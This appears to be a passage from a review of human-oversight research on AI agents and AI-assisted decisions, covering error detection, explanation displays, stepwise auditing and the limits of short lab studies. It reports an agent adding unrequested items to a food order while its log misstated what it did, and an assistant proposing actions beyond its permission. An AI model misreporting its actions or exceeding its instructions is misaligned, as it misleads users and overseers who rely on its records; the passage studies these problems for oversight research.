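One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended with the wrong answer. In another task, the agent added garlic puffs and fries to an order that should have contained only a pizza. Its log listed three added items, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two. Participants found the records long and repetitive.

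The researchers then tested other designs and built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

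An explanation can therefore save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors, and it can give them a reason to trust a bad result. With only 12 participants, the final study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence was large.

Another approach is to involve the user before the agent has finished. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that breaks its work into steps that users can inspect and change. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, 16 people noticed errors that, according to the paper, they would have missed by checking only at the end. The paper concludes that better checking afterwards is not enough and that people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them. This is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 people. Involving people this way on long tasks would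 also give up much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone.

### An hour with many errors

These experiments differ from everyday review in how often the AI was wrong.

| Task | Reviewers | Share of items that were wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 (22%) | About a third of errors corrected |
| Mammogram scores | 27 radiologists | 12 of 50 (24%) | 20% to 46% of misleading cases scored correctly, depending on experience |
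| Job applications | 81 recruiters with an imperfect AI | About 15% or 25% | 74% to 75% of all decisions correct |
| Mock criminal cases | 150 adults | 1 of 3 (33%) | 34% to 43% correct with the wrong verdict in view |
| Emissions figures | 2,784 online workers | 4 of 7 scored (57%) | 31% to 82% of errors caught, depending on type |

Other studies use similar proportions of problem cases. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests how people control an AI assistant, and 7 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed went beyond what it should do. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) showed radiologists equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases, a far higher share of cancers than in routine screening.

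Researchers include many errors in the outputs so that they can measure detection in a short session. If 1% of drafted replies were wrong, a doctor would have to review about 400 replies, instead of 18, to see four errors. People miss more errors when errors are rare, as the baggage experiments showed, so the doctors in the simulation may have done better than they would in an ordinary week. They also knew they were in a study.

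Other differences could make the results too pessimistic. Doctors often know their patients and would have to deal with the consequences of a bad reply, and someone who uses the same system for months can learn where it usually goes wrong. The radiologists had only 50 images to learn how far to trust an unfamiliar product. Several of these experiments used an invented AI, so their results don't depend on an old model's abilities, but the planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a current system's.

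Attention can also change quickly. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI during the first 16 scored applications, but only 7.8 seconds longer during the next 16. Accuracy didn't fall, so they may have become more efficient. Those 32 applications took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether the extra care would settle at a lower level or disappear after a year.

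According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. It argues that researchers are only beginning to learn how people oversee AI in real settings. Research on newer systems often uses the same format. In an experiment described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for example, machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper written by an AI agent.

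Short experiments are better at comparing two designs than at predicting detection rates, because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. But the difference between the designs may not last over years of use. A caseworker who must enter her own judgement before she sees the system's answer will probably think about that judgement the first few times. By the thousandth file, she may enter "medium" every time and wait for the answer.
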